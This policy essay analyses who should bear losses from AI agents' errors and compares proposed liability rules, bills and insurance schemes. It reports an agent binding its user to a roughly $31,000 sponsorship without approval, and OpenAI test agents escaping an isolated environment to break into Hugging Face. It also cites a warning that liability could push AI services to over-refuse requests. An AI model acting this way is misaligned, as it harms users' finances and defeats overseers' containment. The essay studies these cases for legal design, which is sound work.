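In the student experiment, sellers charged more when they were liable. The average price rose from 7.08 to 7.77 points when each buyer faced one seller, but only from 5.35 to 5.42 when four sellers competed. Provider liability would probably raise the prices consumers pay, and the size of the increase would depend on competition.

In case B, a provider that ran only the testing program would have to charge each subscriber $240 more a year to cover the remaining errors, which would double the price of a $20 monthly subscription. Users already bear that $240 as a risk they can't see, so the higher price would mostly make an existing cost visible.

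Liability would add the cost of handling claims. Suppose each claim costs the two sides $3,000 in staff and legal time. If 4% of users claim, that adds $120 per return, twice what the testing program saves. The result changes if liability leads the provider to adopt the automatic check from the earlier example, which cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.85%. Claims then cost about $26 per return, while the check prevents $249 in losses. Liability is therefore easiest to justify where the provider can still prevent many errors or can settle claims cheaply.

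The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a broader version of this objection in 2010. They weighed the costs and benefits of product liability and found the case for it weak for many products (Hylton 2013, which also cites a reply by John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky). One of their reasons is that companies already have to make safe products to keep their customers. That is a good argument when buyers can judge a product's quality, but a poor one when they can't, as with a tax return that is missing credits.

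Some providers might withdraw their services. Sellers in the experiment who were liable and faced competition earned 1.23 points on average, less than the 1.6 they would have received for not trading. The students playing the sellers stayed in the game, but companies would raise prices or leave. Zhang and colleagues warn that excessive liability could also keep out new competitors and make AI services refuse too many requests.

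Withdrawal can hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. Suppose taxpayers who prepare their own returns miss the credit 10% of the time, for an average loss of $600. If the provider withdraws the agent, or if taxpayers reject its higher price, they lose $360 more on average than if they had used it without any compensation. They may not realize this, because people are also poor judges of their own error rates. The risk of withdrawal is a strong reason to let providers limit what they cover, as the tax-software companies do, but it does not justify a cap of $120 or $240 on a $6,000 loss.

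The objection about careless users is strongest where checking is easy. A user who expects a full refund may stop reading dates, just as the expert in the model stops checking when the company pays. Courts can respond by reducing compensation for errors that the user could have caught at a glance, which would not affect case B.

Liability works less well when errors are hard to prove. Suppose users discover and prove only one in ten missed credits. The provider then expects to save only $6 per user by running the tests, because users would never have claimed the other $54. It would still spend $2 on the tests, but it would reject a $10 precaution that saved users $60.

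Verifiability is more useful with AI agents than the experiment suggests. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets because courts often cannot verify whether a service worked. A log may not stop a provider from offering a poor service, but it can help a user prove that the agent read the tuition receipt and did not use it. A regulator could also run the agent on hundreds of returns with known answers, which would reveal errors that users never noticed.

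## Assessing proposals for liability rules made for agents

Scholars, lawmakers and trade groups have drafted rules specifically for AI agents. Economic theory favors making the provider pay for errors the user cannot see, but a proposal can seem to do that and still leave the user in case B with nothing. Four questions help to test each one:

1. Who pays first? A user who is owed $6,000 but has to sue for it may never see the money.
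2. What must the user still check? A duty to check is reasonable for a date and unreasonable for a tax return.
3. Does the rule cover pure economic loss? If not, it does nothing for cases A, B and C.
4. Who must prove what? The provider usually holds the evidence.

### Who chose the means

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) wants courts to ask how the user and the agent divided the planning. The idea draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people act together by fitting their individual plans into a shared one. Yao does not think software can share a plan in this sense. But an agent behaves as if it shared one, so users supervise it less. Losses occur when the agent's steps stop matching what the user agreed to.

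The legal part of the framework borrows the rule on independent contractors. A customer who tells a builder only what to build is generally not liable for the builder's careless methods, while an employer who directs the work usually is. A user who sets a goal and leaves the steps to the agent is more like the customer. If the agent then chooses a harmful method, Yao would hold responsible the company that gave it so much freedom.

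A court would use the log to answer four questions about the step that caused the harm. Did the user set a goal? Does a chain of steps connect the goal to the harmful act? Did the agent have permission for that act? Did it do something irreversible, legally binding or otherwise high-risk without asking? If the agent replaced the user's goal with one of its own, the user bears no responsibility, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

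Yao applies this to an incident The New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing about $31,000 (24,000 Swiss francs). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

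The agent was still pursuing the goal Heyneman had set, since sponsorship is an ordinary way to get into a conference. But it made a large, binding commitment that he had not discussed. For Yao, the main question is whether the interface gave Heyneman a meaningful chance to verify the commitment before the agent made it. The table applies the framework to four versions of the facts.

| What the log shows | Likely result |
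|---|---|
| The agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or approval | The provider or developer bears the loss |
| The agent asked whether to commit 24,000 francs, and Heyneman said yes | Heyneman bears the loss |
| After a specific warning, Heyneman had let the agent sign contracts on its own | They share the loss |
| The provider kept no reliable log | The court can presume the facts against the provider |

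If Heyneman had to pay the whole $31,000, got nothing of value for it, and was 25% at fault for giving the agent too much freedom, the provider would owe him $23,250. His actual loss was reportedly much smaller, because he paid about 4,000 euros and got to attend.

The contractor rule fits Heyneman's case poorly because it determines who pays when a contractor injures someone, not whether a contract binds the customer. A lawyer in private practice is usually an independent contractor and can still bind a client to a settlement. Whether Heyneman owed the sponsorship fee therefore depends on authority. Yao also considers authority, but treats it as part of the same test. Heyneman's claim against the provider would also be for lost money, and the framework creates no general exception to the economic loss rule.

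Yao's best reply is negligent misrepresentation, which can cover lost money. A provider could be liable if its agent presented a guess as an established fact. That could help in case B if the agent falsely wrote that it had checked every credit. However, many American courts reject such claims between parties to a contract.

The framework also includes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which requires the agent to get approval before high-risk acts, show its sources and uncertainty, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. Courts can check for these features without judging the model's reasoning. But in case B, an approval button under the finished return would meet the first requirement without helping the user. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to approval requests and that nobody has yet tested the framework against court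 outcomes. A court that applies the standard should ask whether an ordinary user could have caught the particular error, as well as whether the agent asked for approval.

### When the user could not see the agent's steps

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that a provider cannot hide what its agent is doing and then blame the user for not stepping in.

Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents that copy protected material, and the software neither tells the user about them nor asks for approval. The developer might call the user's inaction a superseding cause, a later event that ends the developer's liability. They reject this argument because the inaction was a foreseeable result of the developer's design. They would put much more blame on a user who told the agent to bypass a competitor's access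 restrictions.

The argument works well in case C if the provider offered no way to review payments before they went out. It is weaker if the user could have turned on a clear approval screen but chose not to. In case B, seeing every step would not have been enough, because a layperson might not have understood what was missing. Courts should therefore extend the argument to steps the user could see but could not realistically judge.

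Mukherjee and Chang also propose a way to prove fault without treating the agent as a person. A court would use the goals the developer gave the agent as evidence of the developer's purpose, the risks the agent predicted as evidence of what the developer could foresee, and the agent's safeguards as evidence of care. If the agent's log in case B recorded "tuition receipt found, credit not assessed", the developer would have difficulty arguing that the error was unforeseeable.

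This could discourage companies from recording their agents' doubts. Yao's rule on missing logs would reduce that risk, because a company could lose a case solely for failing to keep proper records.

Mukherjee and Chang reject giving AI systems legal personality. The European Parliament once recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea. Critics warned that such a "person" might have no money and would shield the companies behind it from liability.

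Their own approach still requires fault, so users would bear the losses that remain after a provider has taken reasonable care.

### Applying the standards for human agents

Many legal rules depend on what a person intended, which is a problem when software caused the harm. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose applying objective standards of conduct and holding the people and companies behind the software responsible. They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

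Under this principle, a tax firm that replaced its accountants with software would owe its clients the same care as before. A general-purpose provider that advertises tax preparation could not easily avoid that duty by saying it never employed accountants, because its customers use the agent in place of one. The principle also applies to users. Someone whose agent publishes a false accusation could not avoid responsibility by saying that neither they nor the software meant any harm.

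Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* starts from the economics of hiring people who know more than their employers. Employers usually rely on pay, supervision and the threat of punishment to keep such people honest. Kolt doubts these tools will work well on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions that are hard to interpret. He calls for agents that take account of people other than the user, ways to make what agents do visible, and liability rules. The paper explains well why users make poor supervisors, but it does not settle how much a provider owes a user who has lost $6,000.

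### A duty of loyalty

*Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, from the American nonprofit Consumer Reports, considers a different standard. It suggests that providers could owe users a duty of loyalty, which would require them to run the agent in the user's best interests.

Consumer Reports compares several designs. In one, the agent logs in with the user's password, which is easy to build but leaves it unclear who is responsible for mistakes. In another, the provider deals with shops under its own identity, with permissions from the user. The provider would then be the user's legal agent and might owe the user a duty of care. This would help the user much more than the current terms of service do, but shops and providers would first have to agree on technical standards.

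A duty of loyalty would be most useful in the case of the laptop that cost $60 less elsewhere. Under ordinary agency law, a disloyal legal agent generally must give up its gains, even if the principal cannot prove a loss. If the provider secretly earned a $15 referral fee, the user could claim the $15 without showing that a better laptop existed. This rule suits tasks that users cannot check because the user only has to prove the payment, which the provider's accounts would show.

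A loyal agent can still make mistakes. The agents in cases A, B and C did not favor anyone over the user, so a duty of loyalty alone would not let the users recover any of the money. Proposals for a duty of loyalty therefore also need a duty of care.

A ban on secret payments would be simpler to enforce than a general duty of loyalty. One participant at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium suggested copying the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act, which prohibits kickbacks for referrals in many home purchases but allows payment for work actually done. A similar law could stop shops from paying AI providers to influence what their agents buy.

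### Certified delegation

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity also raises the question of whether a platform should have to let agents in. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares three answers in an economic model.

If platforms can exclude any agent, a provider may spend a year making its agent work on a shopping site and then be blocked. Providers expect this and invest too little. If users can bring in any agent they like, providers have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and other people. Certified delegation is a compromise in which agents that meet published safety standards get protected access and platforms can still refuse the rest.

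Zhang and Xu suggest dividing responsibility as follows:

- The provider answers for acts outside the user's permission, unsafe automation under its control, missing logs and false claims about compliance.
- The platform answers for excluding certified agents arbitrarily and for negligent login security.
- The account holder answers for fraudulent instructions, deliberate misuse and knowingly overriding required warnings.
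- The certifier answers for corrupt or grossly negligent reviews.

The scheme works well in case C, where the user authorized payments to suppliers and the agent paid a stranger. It also works in case A if the permission specified June. Case B is harder because the user authorized the agent to prepare the return, and the agent did so badly. The provider might be responsible for "unsafe" automation, but a missed tax credit is not obviously a safety problem. The scheme needs a separate duty to do authorized work competently.

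Zhang and Xu would require permission for each kind of task, so an agent allowed to compare laptops would not automatically be allowed to buy one. Irreversible payments and legal filings would need further confirmation. A user who knowingly overrode a clear warning about the payee would therefore share responsibility, but one who confirmed a tax return without understanding it should not, because there was no warning to override.

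Certification can also protect established companies, because they can afford expensive audits that a new competitor may not be able to. In response, Zhang and Xu propose independent certifiers, public oversight, appeals and lighter rules for low-risk tasks. Those safeguards would help, but the model does not establish that this division of liability is the best one, and they do not claim that it does.

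### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would put a similar scheme into American law. Warner released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. It is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would cover online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. These platforms would have to let registered agents act for users on the same terms as the users themselves. The draft would bar an agent from benefiting at the user's expense, causing reasonably foreseeable harm, or acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user could request.

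Nobody could waive these duties by contract, so a provider could not lower its agent's duty of care through a clause that requires users to verify everything. This is the most useful part of the draft for case B.

The enforcement provisions are weaker. The draft places the duties on the agent, which it defines as software, and requires the provider only to take reasonable measures to make the agent comply. It attributes violations to the provider when there is a "pattern or practice" of them. Missing a credit on one tax return would not be a pattern, though the same error on thousands of returns might be.

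The FTC would enforce the Act and count each affected user as a separate violation when calculating a fine. Fines go to the government, but because the draft treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, the agency could also ask a court to order refunds or damages for consumers. The user in case B would have to wait for the FTC to find a pattern and bring a case. Certification would make the FTC's case harder, since a certified provider would be presumed to have complied.

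Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. It also notes that the bill does not address agents that control the user's browser, as Perplexity's assistant does when it uses Amazon.

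Opening platforms to more agents could make them easier to attack. This concern became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Senator Warner's proposal would let platforms set necessary security standards and cut off agents that repeatedly facilitate malicious activity. But the technical systems needed do not exist yet, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. Until they do, a right of access could create new losses without settling who pays for them.

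### Bills that target developers

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 but Congress has not passed, would create federal product liability claims for harm caused by AI systems. It would settle whether AI software is a product and restrict contract terms that limit liability. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so it could let the user in case B avoid the economic loss rule.

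The user would still have to prove the system was defective, unless the developer had broken a specific promise. A company that offers an agent built on another company's model would be liable mainly if it had substantially changed or misused the model. That could be a problem in case B if the model was sound but the provider had set it up badly for tax work.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It could help a person whose reputation an agent had damaged, but it may not help the users in cases A, B and C, who gave the agent its task and so are not third parties in the ordinary sense.

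Many participants at the bankers' symposium thought it was too early to legislate, and some feared that an early rule could become permanent. That is a good reason to avoid detailed technical requirements. But banks and providers are already changing the legal position by writing terms that put the losses on users.

### The directive the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have covered negligence and similar claims outside contract.

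Its most important rule would have let courts presume that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care had caused an AI system's output. The claimant would first have had to prove the breach, and that the output had caused the damage. For ordinary consumer agents, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link between the breach and the output was excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

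In the earlier example, carelessness raises the error rate from 3% to 5%. The user normally loses because carelessness accounts for only 40% of the errors. Under the directive, the court might have presumed that carelessness caused the missed credit. The provider could have rebutted the presumption with test results showing that a careful agent would probably have missed it too. The rule would therefore have mattered most when a provider had not tested its agent or could not produce the results.

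The directive left each country to decide which losses were recoverable, so lost money would still have been easier to claim in France than in Germany. The duty the company broke also had to be meant to prevent that kind of damage, and few rules exist to prevent missed tax credits.

Critics argued that the proposed directive overlapped with the EU's other AI rules. The new Product Liability Directive eases proof in some of the same ways, but it does not cover pure economic loss. Reviving the proposal unchanged would help some users in case B but would not guarantee any of them compensation.

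### Rules written by payment networks

The Consumer Bankers Association suggests the industry consider private network rules that bind developers, shops, marketplaces and banks. Card networks already make banks and shops follow common rules, and companies that break them risk losing access to the network.

In October 2015, American card networks began to put the cost of much counterfeit fraud on whichever side, the shop or the card issuer, had not adopted chip technology. A network could do the same with checks on AI agents. If a provider paid an invoice without comparing the account numbers, the customer's bank could refund the $4,000 in case C and then recover it from the provider, so the customer would not have to wait for the companies to settle any dispute.

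The rule could also help in case A. Card networks now usually recover disputed payments from the seller, but the airline in case A did nothing wrong. A separate category for agent errors would let the bank recover the $1,400 from the provider instead. The network could still reject the claim if a clear approval screen had shown the wrong month.

The companies that write liability rules for agents will protect their own interests, and consumers may have no say. The association acknowledges this risk but replies that private standards can change faster than laws and that card networks already protect customers beyond the legal minimum. The networks' record is encouraging, but several banks responded to AI agents in 2026 by putting more of the risk on customers. Consumer groups would need a real role in writing the rules, and regulators would need the power to reject unfair ones.

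Network rules also would not help in case B, because no payment went wrong. A dispute process, also suggested at the symposium, would suit it better. Under American credit reporting law, a consumer can dispute an error, and the companies involved must investigate. A similar process would let the user ask what data the agent had relied on and require the provider to investigate. The association warns that this could be slow and costly and could expose trade secrets. Speed matters less in case B, where the user found the error years later. The provider could also explain how it had treated a tuition receipt without publishing its model.

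### Insurance and bonds

A right to compensation is of little use if the provider cannot pay. Zhang and Xu suggest that high-risk providers might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. With a surety bond, another company guarantees to pay valid claims up to a fixed sum if the provider does not, and can then recover the money from the provider.

The size of the bond has to match the possible losses. If a provider has one million tax users and misses a $6,000 credit for 5% of them, those 50,000 users lose $300 million in total. A $1 million bond would fully compensate only 166 of them.

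One participant at the bankers' symposium proposed that states license providers and require bonds, as they do for companies that transmit money. Others objected that obtaining such licenses across the country can cost more than $1 million and take two years or longer. A bond that grew with the number of users would be fairer to new companies than a large fixed one.

Liability insurance normally pays only what the provider legally owes. If a valid contract caps the user's claim at $240, the insurer owes at most $240. Compulsory insurance would therefore help in case B only if lawmakers also made the provider liable for the full loss. Britain did something similar for self-driving cars by requiring the insurer to compensate victims first.

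Insurers disagree about whether to cover AI liability. Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for other policies. Yao gives examples of insurers moving toward coverage, including the AI liability insurance for small businesses that a Munich Re subsidiary launched in March 2026.

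Exclusions from general liability policies would affect the ibuprofen example more than case B, because those policies mainly cover injury and property damage. A provider's liability for a missed credit would usually fall under professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance.

Insurers have good reason to worry about many errors happening at once. Accountants who work separately tend to make different mistakes, but one faulty model update could affect every user on the same day. If an update caused just 1% of a million users to lose a $6,000 credit, the losses would total $60 million. Insurers can respond with coverage limits, higher premiums for providers without good safeguards, and contracts that pass part of the risk to other insurers. If insurers still won't sell cover, a law that makes insurance compulsory would force providers out of the market.

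### What the user in case B would get

The table applies the main proposals to the missed $6,000 credit. In the first column of answers, "User" means the user bears the loss until someone wins a claim.

| Proposal | Who pays first? | What must the user check? | Is the $6,000 covered? | Who must prove what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction-based framework | User | What the interface gives a meaningful chance to verify | Only through an exception such as misrepresentation | The user proves fault, but missing logs count against the provider |
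| Operational agency | User | Nothing that the design hid | Only if existing law covers it | The user proves fault from the agent's goals, predictions and safeguards |
| Certified delegation | User, unless a bond or insurance pays | Required warnings and confirmations | Unclear, because the agent did an authorized task badly | The provider must keep logs, but the burden of proof is open |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | User | No contract term can reduce the agent's duties | Possibly, if the FTC seeks compensation | The FTC proves a violation, against a presumption if the provider is certified |
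| AI LEAD Act | User | No specific duty to check tax rules | Probably | The user proves a defect or a broken promise |
| Withdrawn EU directive | User | National law decides | In some countries | The user proves a breach, and the court may presume that it caused the error |
| Payment network rules | The bank, for payments only | The network decides | No | The network decides |
| Compulsory liability insurance | User, unless the law makes the insurer pay first | No change | Only if the provider is liable | No change |

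Warner's June draft could help this user with fairly small changes. It already has a duty of care that providers cannot waive and a duty to keep records. Congress could make the provider responsible for a single breach, let users sue for lost money, and presume against a provider that lost the log. Congress could also require providers to pay small, well-documented claims within a fixed period and dispute them later, so that users get their money sooner.
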